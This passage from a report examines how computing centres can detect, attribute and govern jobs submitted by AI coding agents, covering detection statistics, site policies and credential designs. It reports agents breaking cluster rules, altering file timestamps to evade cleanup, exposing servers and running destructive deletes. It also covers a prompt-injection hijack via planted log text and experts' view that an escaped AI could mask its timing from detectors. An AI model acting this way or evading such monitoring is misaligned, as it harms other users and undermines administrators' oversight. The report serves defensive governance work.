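Commands belong to a session, so a centre that wants to label job 48213 from the `sed` calls around it first has to link the job to the session that submitted it. It can then usually look for a harness in that session, and a harness is better evidence than the commands. Shell behaviour is more useful for finding harnesses that the centre doesn't know about. If an unfamiliar program runs four commands a minute, reads files in slices and never opens an editor, an administrator has good reason to investigate.

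Slurm records job length, cancellation and partition for every job if accounting is on, so these measures don't have this problem. A centre could test its whole job history without monitoring processes.

### Short jobs as a test for agents

Suppose a centre labels every job that finishes within one minute as an agent's. At Harvard, 32.7% of agents' jobs and 9.3% of people's would meet this test. But the chance that a short job came from an agent also depends on the base rate, the share of all jobs that agents submit.

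If agents submit 55.8% of jobs, as at Harvard, then 558 of every 1,000 jobs are theirs and 442 are people's. About 182 of the agents' jobs and 41 of the people's finish within a minute, so about 82% of jobs that short come from agents.

At a centre where agents submit only 5% of jobs, the same 1,000 jobs would include 50 from agents and 950 from people. About 16 of the agents' jobs and 88 of the people's would finish within a minute, so a short job would be an agent's only about 16% of the time. In general, if agents submit a share *p* of all jobs:

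P(agent | short job) = 0.327*p* / (0.327*p* + 0.093(1 − *p*))

The calculation applies Bayes' rule to percentages from Zheng and colleagues, who do not propose this test. Its result depends on the 55.8%, which is in doubt. If the agent share at Harvard were really 23%, about 51% of short jobs there would come from agents.

The test also misses the 67.3% of agents' jobs that run for longer than a minute. If agents' share of jobs is 55.8%, the test would label about 58% of all jobs correctly, only slightly better than the 56% a centre would get by calling every job an agent's. If the share is 5%, the test would label about 88% correctly, which is worse than the 95% from calling every job a person's.

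The same calculation for other fields in Slurm's records gives similar results:

| Test for an agent | Correct when it flags a job, 55.8% agent share | Correct when it flags a job, 5% agent share | Agents' jobs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within one minute | 82% | 16% | 67% |
| Cancelled | 85% | 19% | 90% |
| Sent to the test partition | 82% | 16% | 99% |
| Finished within five minutes | 57% | 5% | 44% |

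The five-minute test barely helps to tell agents' jobs from people's, because nearly equal proportions of both have finished by then. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the two have similar distributions of job length, except that agents also run many very short jobs. How well such a test works therefore depends heavily on the cut-off a centre chooses, and the best cut-off could differ between clusters.

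Combining tests might help. If agents accounted for 5% of jobs, and length and cancellation were independent within each group, about 45% of the jobs that were both short and cancelled would be agents' jobs. Length and cancellation probably aren't independent, since cancelling a job often cuts it short. The true figure could be higher or lower, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many jobs were both short and cancelled.

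### Would the Harvard rates hold elsewhere?

The calculations assume that agents and people at another centre behave as they did at Harvard. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their agent users and human users are different populations, and that this may explain some of the differences. Agents accounted for a larger share of GPU-hours than of CPU-hours, so perhaps agent users are more likely to train machine-learning models. A student who develops models may have submitted many short trial jobs even before using an agent, in which case short jobs are partly a sign of the student's field. A fairer test would compare jobs that the same people submitted with and without an agent, preferably on the same project, but the study didn't make that comparison.

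Rates among people can also vary between centres. In 2024, before Claude Code existed, 3.4% of jobs at IN2P3 were cancelled, about one and a half times the rate for people at Harvard. Small differences like this can cause large errors in estimates of the share of jobs that agents submit. Suppose 15% of a centre's jobs finish within a minute. The Harvard rates would then imply that agents submit about 24% of its jobs. But if 12% of people's jobs at that centre are that short, rather than Harvard's 9.3%, the estimate falls to about 14%.

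Nobody has checked the labels against independent evidence either. Zheng and colleagues assigned them by ancestry, so a classifier trained on their data would learn to reproduce the ancestry rule's mistakes too. For example, if somebody starts a homemade harness in a terminal, the rule labels its commands human-driven. Random mistakes make the two groups look more alike than they are, while systematic ones could bias the comparison in either direction. A centre could check its labels by asking volunteers for their harness transcripts and seeing how it labelled the jobs whose numbers appear in them.

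People's automated work can also look like an agent's. Someone can type a loop that queries the scheduler every few seconds, or use a tuning program that starts many short trials and cancels the poor ones. The Harvard rule counts such a program as human if it runs from a terminal and excludes it if it runs from a timer. The exclusion is sensible when there is no evidence either way, but it removes some of the human work that most resembles an agent's, so a classifier could look more accurate on the labelled data than it would be on the whole cluster.

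Some agents also look like ordinary users in Slurm's records. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin told not to poll averaged about two jobs a day. Its training jobs ran for minutes to days, and waiting in the queue was often the longest part of a cycle. A test for short jobs would miss most of the agent's work, and one for frequent polling would probably miss all of it.

That agent's behaviour depended partly on its researchers' rules. After it once broke the ban on training on login nodes, they added a wrapper script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job. Similarly, a centre that advises agents on polling or job length could remove the differences it uses to detect them. The advice might still be worth giving, since fewer pointless queries help everyone on the cluster.

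### Behavioural detection outside clusters

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) explain why more data would not always solve the problem. They studied how a company could find unapproved agents on its Windows computers, and they distinguish evidence of a program's behaviour from evidence of its identity. Behaviour includes the processes the program starts and the number and timing of its network connections. Identity includes its name and that of the service it contacts. They call two programs that behave the same but have different identities "behavioural twins".

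One of their examples is a script that contacts a model provider and runs commands in a shell. They compare it with an otherwise identical script that has the same shell and pattern of connections but contacts an ordinary web service. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both scripts the same label, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other script.

Researchers tested 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, five times each on one workstation. One of their two behavioural rules flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted outbound connection and had started a shell. Both rules flagged every behavioural twin, meaning a workload that behaves like an agent but isn't one. Their own detector, which also checks whether a program is contacting a known model service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs,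 but it detected agents that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three.

Canale and Soulis concede that their experiment is too small to rank detectors, and that finer timing might separate real agents from real automation, for instance if commands tend to begin just after a model's response ends. But their argument also applies to a cluster's job records. A tuning program that submits eight short trials and then a long run can leave the same pattern of times, job lengths and cancellations as Maria's agent. To tell them apart, a centre would need evidence of identity, such as a connection from one of her processes to a model provider. It could look for those connections on a login node, but an agent on her laptop would connect to the provider from the laptop.

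Other researchers report high accuracy, but most of them set out to distinguish one agent from another. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy network services that prompt attacking agents to reveal how they work. They identified which of 15 models an agent used with about 90% accuracy and, in a separate experiment, which of four harnesses it used with 92% accuracy. They also describe an earlier system, Trace, which correctly identified the model family in 98% of sessions from the shell commands used on a decoy machine. That result covers seven models and one type of task.

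These results do not show how well the methods would separate agents from people, because a classifier that can only answer with a model's name will name one even when a person typed the commands. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) has the same limitation. Its classifier identified which of five agents had submitted a proposed code change, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases) of 97.2% on 33,580 changes. The paper leaves for future work tests on people's submissions that contain agents' code.

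Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, did include people. They compared more than 14,000 recorded human browser sessions, 5,000 simulated bots and 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. When they trained classifiers only to separate people from bots, a neural network mistook 39.1% of agent sessions for human ones, a transformer 34.5% and a random forest 30.0%. When they added "agent" as a third category, three types of model identified every agent in all 30 runs.

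The classifiers' apparent success came from detecting Playwright, the software that controlled the browser, which doesn't produce the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does. Choudhary and colleagues say that the signal is not evidence of an agent's reasoning. The tasks also differed, since the people were solving CAPTCHAs while the agents filled in forms, read pages and used menus. On a cluster, the closest equivalent to the missing mouse movements would be a command that arrives without a terminal, but ordinary scripts often send those too.

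Timing alone is easy to imitate. An early detection system, *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), combined timing with instructions planted where an attacking agent would read them, to reduce false alarms. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) interviewed three experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. The experts thought such a system could easily disguise its timing. One added that an agent with no deadline might divide a large task into steps that happen to follow a human rhythm, without trying to deceive anyone.

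None of these studies measures how often a detector would mistake a person's shell session on a research cluster for an agent's. A centre would need that error rate, and an estimate of the share of its own activity that comes from agents, before it could rely on behaviour to label a particular job as an agent's.

### Who led the work?

A centre could know that an agent submitted a job without knowing who decided to run it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. On a cluster, that could mean that Maria chose the experiment while the agent wrote the script and called `sbatch`. The Harvard rule would label the submission agent-driven, which correctly describes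 the process but omits Maria's decision.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to measure who leads a piece of work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates tasks in Anthropic's AI research and development from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It rated no measured area as fully autonomous.

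The index assigns leadership by how much direction a person gives, whereas the Harvard rule depends on which program started a command. If Maria told an agent exactly which script to submit, the work might belong at AL3 or lower, but if she only asked for a better model, it might belong at AL4. The Harvard rule would treat the two submissions identically. Anthropic rates well over half of its research work at AL3, where AI does a great deal but a person directs it closely, and neither "agent" nor "human" alone describes that work.

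The two percentages are therefore not comparable. Harvard's 55.8% is a share of jobs on one cluster, and Anthropic's 26% is a share of one company's research work. They also rest on different evidence. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation, which can show what somebody asked for. Mint does not report the rules for rating a task, so it is hard to judge how consistently raters would separate "collaborates" from "leads".

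Anthropic can also count agents more easily than a university can, because a company can count the agents on a platform built for them without inferring anything from their behaviour. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that all their actions pass through a monitor before they run.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the automation scale, has suggested that companies sort their AI usage logs by activity, such as "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next". Those categories would separate Maria's part of the tuning job from the agent's more clearly than a single label would. A cluster's operators could apply them only if they had the harness's transcripts.

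## Should a computing centre treat an agent's job as the user's own?

Centres that have published rules for agents generally hold the user responsible for whatever an agent does, but they differ on whether the agent may submit jobs without asking. Zheng and colleagues want clusters to treat agents as principals in their own right. The choice affects who is responsible for Maria's two jobs, what staff can find out about them and what staff can stop.

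### Holding the user responsible

In *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC) holds users accountable for everything an agent does under their accounts, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has the same rule and adds that nobody can hold the agent itself accountable. The Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warns users that "The agent did it" will not excuse deleted data or an overloaded scheduler.

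There are good practical reasons to treat an agent's job as the user's own. Maria chose the agent, gave it the task and decided how closely to watch it. She can explain the work to staff, and she has a budget that the centre can charge. The rule also needs only the User field that Slurm already records, so Maria answers for `tune.sh` and `final.sh` even if nobody works out which software submitted them.

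But the rule doesn't help staff work that out. RCAC logs the applications people run and the contents of their batch scripts, but an agent's script looks like any other. Staff may stop a disruptive agent without notice if they can find it. They would also have to find and cancel its jobs, because ending Maria's harness on the login node would not cancel job 48213, which would go on to submit `final.sh`.

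The rule is also easier to defend for costs than for blame. Suppose text planted in a log leads Maria's agent to read another project's files, as in Li's example of a hijacked agent. It seems fair to ask her to help repair the damage, but harder to justify punishing her as if she had opened the files on purpose. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that a site checks the user's identity and ownership of resources, but does not keep checking whether an agent's actions match the user's task. To judge Maria's conduct, a centre needs other evidence of whether they did.

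LUMI also restricts where an agent may hold its user's credentials. Its terms of use forbid sharing them, which LUMI says includes giving access to an agent on a system the user doesn't control, such as an online chatbot that can run commands. The user may not get around this by starting a server on LUMI that relays such an agent's commands. An agent on the user's own workstation may use the SSH keys stored there. In both cases a model in a provider's data centre may be choosing the commands, so the rule depends on who controls the machine with the key, not on whether a person or a model chooses the commands.

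### Building the rule into a gateway

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around the user's responsibility for the agent's actions. Studio is a website where researchers build and run scientific workflows with help from agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It sends jobs to HTCondor, which schedules them as Slurm does on Maria's cluster. When a researcher logs in with a university account, Studio starts a private container and creates an HTCondor token in that person's name. Every process in the container, including the agent, runs under the researcher's user ID and with that token, so the agent has no permissions that the researcher lacks.

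Thareja and colleagues want facilities to "attribute every agent action to a user", and Studio does this. But that doesn't help distinguish the agent from the user in the scheduler's records. If Maria pressed Studio's Run button herself, her jobs would carry the same identity as the ones her agent submitted.

Studio adds approval controls and telemetry. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. It also has to ask before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands, so Maria's agent would have had to wait until she came back from lunch.

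One approval can cover many jobs. In one test, an agent repaired a workflow that reconstructs the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole. Two runs had failed because three software containers were missing. The user typed two prompts and approved the repair, and the resubmitted workflow completed all 55 of its jobs. A record of that approval would show that the user agreed to the run, but not that they had examined each job.

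Studio's telemetry always records how many tokens each user's agent consumes, which model it uses and how long its tool calls take. It keeps prompts, replies and the shell commands the agent runs only for users who opt in. Without Maria's consent, staff could see that her agent was active when a job arrived, but not that the agent submitted it. If she consented, they would have the conversation on the platform's own servers rather than depending on a transcript in her home directory.

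So far, Studio's users have mostly been its developers and collaborators who already know the workflow software. The version for Slurm clusters has run only on a three-node test system with three test users. The published cases show that the controls work, but not whether people read what they approve.

### Banning unattended agents

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* also holds users responsible, but it bans agents from working unattended on the university's clusters. It defines an autonomous workflow as one in which an agent may repeatedly act "without individual human approval" until it meets an objective, condition or threshold that the user set. Its examples include an agent that repeatedly changes code, runs it and evaluates the result, and one that submits jobs based on earlier results. Under the policy, instructions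 in a prompt do not count as human oversight. Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project, in which an agent chose and submitted its own experiments, fits this definition closely.

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a shorter version of the policy, lets an agent run commands that the user has explicitly reviewed and approved. The university's reasons for the ban are that agents behave unpredictably, may get around safeguards and take actions that are hard to reconstruct.

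Zheng and colleagues oppose bans, but some of what they saw at Harvard supports these worries. Agents ran computations on login nodes, changed file timestamps to stop the cluster from cleaning up temporary files, and opened a server to the public internet without a password. The command `rm -rf $VAR/`, which deletes a folder named by a variable, ran with an empty variable in 3.5% of its uses. With an empty variable, it tries to delete the entire filesystem. An approval prompt lets a person catch this if they notice that the variable is empty.

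NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, warns of "approval fatigue", in which users face so many routine prompts that their approval becomes meaningless. At the median rate that Zheng and colleagues measured, an agent issues a command about every 17 seconds. Arizona's full policy recommends approval only for consequential commands, which would reduce the number of prompts. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), similarly tells users to turn off automatic approval and review job scripts before an agent submits them.

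Under Arizona's rules, Maria's agent broke the ban when it submitted `tune.sh` while she was at lunch. If she had stayed and approved that command, the case would be less clear. `tune.sh` uses a fixed rule to pick the best of eight learning rates and submit `final.sh`, as tuning scripts did long before agents existed, and the university encourages ordinary machine-learning work. If the agent had read the eight results and chosen the final run without asking her, it would have been running a prohibited autonomous workflow. Slurm's records could look almost the same whether the script or the agent chose the final run.

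Arizona partly deals with this uncertainty by letting staff act on suspicion. To protect its systems, data and other users, the centre may end jobs or sessions when behaviour is "consistent with an autonomous or improperly supervised AI agent", even if the user's intent is unclear. Staff then contact the user when practical. They can therefore stop a runaway process before identifying it, which is sensible if it is doing damage. But the policy gives no test for such behaviour, and a person's tuning program may behave the same way. If a ban succeeded, a larger share of the jobs staff flagged would be people's. For example, if agents' share of all jobs fell to 1%, the Harvard rates imply that agents would account for only about 3% of jobs shorter than a minute.

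After an incident, Arizona also expects researchers to help staff identify what an agent did. Maria's transcript would be the best evidence, but it would also show that she broke the ban, giving her a reason to delete it or say nothing. At Purdue she would have less reason to hide it, because she is accountable whether or not an agent typed the command.

### Recognising agents as separate principals

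Zheng and colleagues argue that a ban on agents would sacrifice their benefits and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same shell, filesystem and scheduler commands as people. They also reject treating agents as ordinary users, because they think the load and security problems would grow as more people adopt agents. They want centres to treat agents as "first-class principals", with interfaces and policies suited to how agents work.

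Their discussion of limits gives the clearest practical reason. Suppose a centre wants to stop agents from searching the shared filesystem too often. A limit on each process would fail, because a harness starts a new process for every command. A limit on Maria's account would restrict her own work too, and would apply to all her agents together. If each agent were a separate principal, the centre could limit or suspend one while Maria kept working. The User field could also name the agent, so staff would not have to infer which jobs came from it.

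The paper doesn't explain how an agent would authenticate or who would be responsible for it. Some of its other proposals, such as faster service for genuine trial jobs, would require the scheduler to recognise an agent's request, but the agent might not need its own login. If agents did have logins, a person would presumably have to register as the owner of each one, since somebody has to pay for the agent's jobs.

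A rule that agents must submit jobs under their own names is hard to enforce for the same reason as a ban. A separate principal would identify agents whose users and harnesses cooperate, but an agent that still had Maria's credentials could use all of her commands and submit jobs as her.

Harvard's cluster shows that a centre can decide who is responsible for an agent's jobs without being able to tell which jobs are the agent's. FASRC, which runs the cluster and employs two of the paper's eight authors, makes account holders responsible for their agents' actions, any data the agents lose and any costs they run up. Under those rules, Maria would clearly be responsible for both jobs. Yet the researchers still had to infer which activity on the cluster came from agents. FASRC could keep its rule and still give agents separate principals, holding Maria responsible for an agent registered in her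 name just as it does for her account.

### What other centres do

Some centres that hold the user responsible already treat agents differently when they can recognise them. NERSC has begun to deploy safeguards against troublesome agent behaviour on its Perlmutter supercomputer. Its *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* warns that these safeguards don't cover an agent that sends commands from a laptop over SSH, because the agent "appears as you the user". NERSC gives the same warning about Codex. It recommends running the harness on Perlmutter and using the desktop app on the laptop only as an interface.

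Other centres give different advice about where to run agents. RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gautschi* lets users choose between the cluster and their own machine. Clemson's *AI Code Assistants* and the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* tell users to run agents on compute nodes, not login nodes. This protects the shared login nodes, but login-node monitoring then doesn't cover the agents.

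The University of Southern California's research computing centre, CARC, puts its controls inside the harness. Its *AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) describes settings for Claude Code and Codex that CARC installs on every login and compute node. A program checks each shell or file action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user, and writes the decision to an audit log. Before the agent runs `sbatch`, the program shows the user the script and asks for approval. This log could be good evidence that an agent proposed Maria's first submission. However, the check happens before Slurm assigns a job number, so staff would still have to match the entry to job 48213. The log would also miss the second submission, because `tune.sh` calls `sbatch` without going through the agent. CARC also acknowledges that users can install their own copy of Codex, outside these controls.

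The rules at six centres give staff different powers over a job like Maria's:

| Centre | Before an agent submits a job | What the centre can stop |
|---|---|---|
| RCAC, Purdue | The user should tell it to set a time limit | Staff may stop a disruptive agent without notice |
| LUMI | The user should check the job's settings | Staff may end disruptive processes |
| University of Arizona | The user must approve the submission | Staff may end jobs and sessions on suspicion |
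| NERSC | The user should review proposed actions | Safeguards cover agents that run on Perlmutter |
| CARC, Southern California | The installed controls ask the user | The controls block some commands automatically |
| Aalto University | Sample instructions tell the agent to ask | Staff may end processes that threaten stability |

Aalto University comes closest to asking users to declare their agents. Its *AI Agents on HPC* asks them to tell staff which agent they use and how, in a daily video session or a chat channel. It also directs coding tools to a separate login server. This narrows the search for agents but doesn't identify them, because people who write their own code in editors such as PyCharm are supposed to use the same server. A declaration also describes only how a person generally uses agents, so it can't show whether an agent submitted a particular job.

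None of the six centres' guides to agents tells users to label each job an agent submits. Swinburne's *Tracking LIGO Job Usage* already asks researchers who work with data from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, to put a tag in each job's Slurm comment. A centre could ask for an agent tag in the same way and add the request to the instruction files that harnesses read at the start of a session. The tag would still be self-reported, and Maria's agent would need to put it on `final.sh` as well as `tune.sh`.

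## How would a separate credential for each agent work?

A tag in a comment field is only as reliable as the person or agent that writes it. A separate credential would put the agent's identity into the request that the scheduler checks. Maria's agent could have its own Unix account, or it could carry a token that names both Maria and the agent. Separate accounts already work with Slurm, but they create a lot of administrative work. A token describes the relationship between Maria and her agent better, but Slurm ignores the part that names the agent.

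### An account for the agent

Suppose the centre creates an account called `maria-agent`, with UID 31055, and adds it to the lab's budget. It also sets up `sudo`, the command for running a program as another user, so that Maria can start programs as `maria-agent` but the agent can't start programs as Maria. She launches the harness through `sudo`, so every process the harness starts has UID 31055, and MUNGE authenticates that UID as it did 20417.

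| Field | Under Maria's login | Under the agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| User and UID for `tune.sh` | maria, 20417 | maria-agent, 31055 |
| User and UID for `final.sh` | maria, 20417 | maria-agent, 31055 |
| Account (the budget) | vision-lab | vision-lab |
| WorkDir | /home/maria/classifier | /projects/vision-lab/classifier |

The record for `final.sh` improves the most. A job runs under the UID that submitted it, so when `tune.sh` calls `sbatch` on gpu07, the new job also belongs to `maria-agent`. This holds even if the script drops its environment variables or resubmits itself for weeks.

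But Maria's name is no longer in the record, so the centre has to keep a list of who owns each agent account. The list needs dates, and the centre has to keep old entries, because accounting records outlast accounts. On the login node, the audit log already links Maria to the agent account, because the login ID survives `sudo`. The entry for `sbatch` would contain `auid=20417 uid=31055`, where the first number is Maria's and the second is the agent's. If the agent logs in over SSH with its own key, both numbers are the agent's.

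The User field would show that someone or something used the agent's account, but not that a model chose the command. Maria can open a shell as `maria-agent` and type `sbatch` herself, and she may need to use the account to cancel a job or repair a file.

File permissions would probably cause the most daily trouble. If Maria's home directory is private, the agent can't read her training code there, so the working directory in the table has moved to a project folder. Files the agent creates belong to `maria-agent`, and Maria can edit them only if their permissions let her. An administrator can make new files in the folder belong to the lab's group, or set finer rules with access control lists.

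Adding the agent to all of Maria's groups is easy, but it gives the agent access to everything those groups share. If the centre instead gives it access to only the classifier folder, the separate account also improves security. In Li's example of a hijacked agent, an account outside project B could not have read that project's files, whatever an attacker had planted in the log.

Extra accounts can also distort priorities. Many sites use Slurm's fair-share system, which lowers a user's priority when they use more than their set share of the budget. If `maria-agent` gets its own share, Maria has two shares and her colleagues have one each, unless an administrator splits one share between her two accounts.

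The centre has to create and remove all these accounts. UIDs must match across the cluster, so each account has to exist on every machine before the agent can submit jobs. When Maria leaves, the centre must close her agent's account as well as her own, and cancel the agent's queued jobs and timers. If it later gives the agent's UID, 31055, to someone else, that person will own any files the agent left behind.

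Site rules may not allow such an account. Many centres open accounts only for named people who have accepted the terms of use, and some check identity or nationality. An agent can't accept terms or confirm a login on a phone. SchedMD also assumes that users are people when it advises that a user name should refer to the same person on every machine. A centre could treat `maria-agent` as a service account for which Maria has signed, but it would then have to write rules for such accounts.

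### A token that names Maria and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard with which a person can let one program use another service without giving it a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension for trading one security token for another. The extension, also known as RFC 8693, has been a published standard since 2020. Applied to Maria's cluster, it could work like this:

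1. Maria signs in to the university's login service and gets a token. The token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for her. (A claim is one labelled piece of information in a token.)
2. The harness gets its own token, which identifies it as the agent `maria-tuner`. A SPIFFE identity could serve here.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the login service, Maria's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It asks for a token that lets it submit jobs.
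4. The login service checks both and decides whether its policy allows the request. If so, it issues a new token.

The contents of the new token, with invented values, might be:

```
{
  "iss": "university-login",
  "aud": "cluster-gateway",
  "iat": 1791288600,
  "exp": 1791290400,
  "scope": "submit-jobs",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "maria-tuner" }
}
```

The outer `sub` names the subject, Maria, and `act` names the actor, the agent. The other claims identify the issuer and the intended recipient, limit the token to submitting jobs and make it expire after half an hour.

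If `maria-tuner` passed the task to a second agent, another exchange could put the second agent in `act` and nest `maria-tuner` inside it. A service that receives such a token must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, because earlier actors are included just for information.

Jones and colleagues contrast delegation with impersonation. To impersonate Maria, the harness sends her token without an `actor_token`. The new token then has `sub` but no `act`, so its recipient can't distinguish the agent from Maria. Impersonation in this sense is legitimate, and the login service can still limit what the token permits and how long it lasts. The login service may also be able to identify which program requested the token, even if the recipient can't.

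An agent that simply runs under Maria's login leaves the same kind of record as impersonation, but without any such limits.

A delegation token shows that the login service accepted the agent as acting for Maria, but not that she wanted a particular job. The example token would be equally valid for `tune.sh` and for an unrelated job that the agent submitted because of hostile text. Ending Maria's session also doesn't necessarily end the agent's authority. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old ones, so the issuer would have to pass on a cancellation separately or rely on short expiry times.

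### What Slurm does with the token

Slurm accepts JSON Web Tokens if a site turns them on. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* requires a token to include a creation time, an expiry time and a user name. Slurm looks for the name in the claim `sun`, short for "Slurm UserName", or in `username`. The example token has neither, so the site would have to set `userclaimfield=sub` to make Slurm read the name from `sub` instead. The job would then belong to `maria`.

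The agent's name can't get from the token to the accounting database. In SchedMD's *auth_jwt.c*, an older copy of the code that checks these tokens, the plugin verifies the signature, checks the expiry time, copies out the user name and frees the decoded token from memory. It never reads `act`, and the functions that could pass extra identity data to the rest of Slurm return nothing.

Newer versions of Slurm can read more from the token, but SchedMD lists only details of the Unix user: numeric IDs, groups, home directory, shell and a free-text description called `gecos`. AWS lists much the same details for its hosted Slurm service. A site could put "Maria's agent" in `gecos`, but `sacct` has no field that would show it.

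Using tokens can remove one clue, the address of the submitting machine. MUNGE gives the controller this address, but in the older token plugin, the function that should return the host returns nothing. A comment in the code gives the reason as "No way to encode this in a useful manner".

A site could map the agent, rather than Maria, to the Slurm user if the login service added a text claim with the value `maria-agent` and `userclaimfield` pointed to that claim. The example token's `act` claim wouldn't work because it contains a nested object, and the plugin expects plain text. With the new claim, Slurm would run the job as `maria-agent`, so the centre would need the Unix account after all, and the User field would omit Maria.

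### Recording the agent at a gateway

A submission gateway could record the agent's name before Slurm drops it. SchedMD describes a suitable setup, in which an authenticating proxy sits in front of slurmrestd, the Slurm service that accepts requests over the web. The proxy can check identities by any method the site chooses, then pass Slurm the username for each request.

For Maria's first job, the gateway would verify the token, read both names and submit `tune.sh` as `maria`. Slurm would return the job number, 48213. The gateway could log Maria, the agent, the request and the job number in one entry, so an investigator wouldn't have to match records by time. It could also use an administrator's identity to set the job's AdminComment to something like `agent=maria-tuner session=c41e`. `sacct` would then show Maria in the User field and her agent in a field that neither of them can edit.

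To do this, the gateway needs a credential that can act for any user. SchedMD warns that the power to create Slurm's tokens is equivalent to root access on the cluster, so an attacker who took over the gateway could submit jobs as anyone. An attacker who took over the university's login service could do the same if Slurm accepted that service's tokens directly. SchedMD recommends a proxy for sites that can't trust their login system with that much power.

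`final.sh` would also bypass the gateway. The running job, `tune.sh`, doesn't receive the proxy's tokens and authenticates with MUNGE or Slurm's own plugin. When it calls `sbatch` to submit `final.sh`, the request goes straight to the controller as Maria's.

An agent could avoid the gateway and give its token to `sbatch` in the `SLURM_JWT` environment variable, which `sbatch` copies into the job by default. But Slurm's tokens last 30 minutes by default, so a job that waited an hour in the queue would start with an expired one. If the job's script then ran `sbatch` itself, that second call would probably fail or, if the script had removed the variable first, submit the new job as an ordinary request from Maria.

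A job-submit plugin covers more submissions, because the controller runs it on every request, including those from compute nodes. The plugin gets the job's description and the submitter's UID, but not the token. The gateway would therefore have to write the agent's name into the description and sign it. The plugin would check the signature before copying the name into AdminComment. Without a signature, any of Maria's processes could write the same text. The signature should also cover the script, or a process could reuse the signature for another job.

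For `final.sh`, the plugin could use another clue, the environment variable in which Slurm gives every job its own job number. `sbatch` normally includes that variable when one job submits another. If the plugin found 48213 there, it could write `parent=48213` in the new job's AdminComment, and the accounting record would then point back to the first job. A script can change or remove the variable, so this would help with ordinary chains of jobs but not with chains that somebody wanted to hide.

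### What counts as one agent?

Both designs need a rule for deciding when two pieces of activity belong to the same agent. "Agent" could mean a product, one user's installation of it, a single session, or a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task).

The table estimates how many identities each rule would create at a centre where 300 people use agents. (At Harvard, 19.5% of 1,611 users would be about 314.) For illustration, it assumes five products, two machines per user, three sessions per user on each of 20 working days, and four subagents per session.

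| One agent is | What an investigator learns from its name | Identities in a month |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Which company's software submitted the job | 5 |
| An installation | Whose copy it was, and on which machine | 600 |
| A session | Which conversation led to the job, and so which transcript to read | 18,000 |
| A subagent | Which part of the session led to it | 72,000 |

A product's name is enough to block a faulty release everywhere, and a delegation token containing that name would still list Maria as the subject. But the name would make a very bad Unix account. If everyone's copy of Claude Code ran as `claude-code`, staff would learn less from the accounting record than they do now, because they wouldn't know whose budget or data to ask about.

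Accounts work best when each agent installation has its own, because an installation has one owner and changes rarely, and staff can suspend one without suspending the others. But an account per installation can't distinguish between three sessions that Maria runs at once from the same machine. Only a separate identity for each session can do that. Creating 18,000 Unix accounts a month would be impractical, but a login service can issue that many short-lived tokens automatically.

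Separate identities for subagents are of limited use because some harnesses run subagents as extra conversations inside one process, where they share a UID and any credential that process can reach. The operating system can't identify which subagent called `sbatch`, so the harness would have to report it. A log entry with the harness's own session and subagent numbers would be about as informative as a separate credential.

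A reasonable compromise would be to name the installation as the actor and attach the session ID. Jones and colleagues allow an `act` claim to include more information about the actor, so a token could carry both.

No standard has settled what counts as one agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft by employees of companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, would give each agent exactly one identifier. It defines an agent as running software that interacts repeatedly with a language model and with tools until some stopping condition is met. If Maria's harness finishes one task at noon and starts another at one o'clock, it could be one agent or two under that definition.

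*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), another draft, proposes identifying an "agent client instance", which is narrower than a product. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks readers whether the information in an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed.

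### How grid computing handled automated clients

Scientific grids, which let researchers run jobs at many computing centres, faced similar problems about twenty years ago. Users proved who they were with personal certificates protected by passphrases. When a monitoring program or web portal submitted jobs at night, nobody was there to type the passphrase, and leaving a person's certificate unprotected on a server was unsafe.

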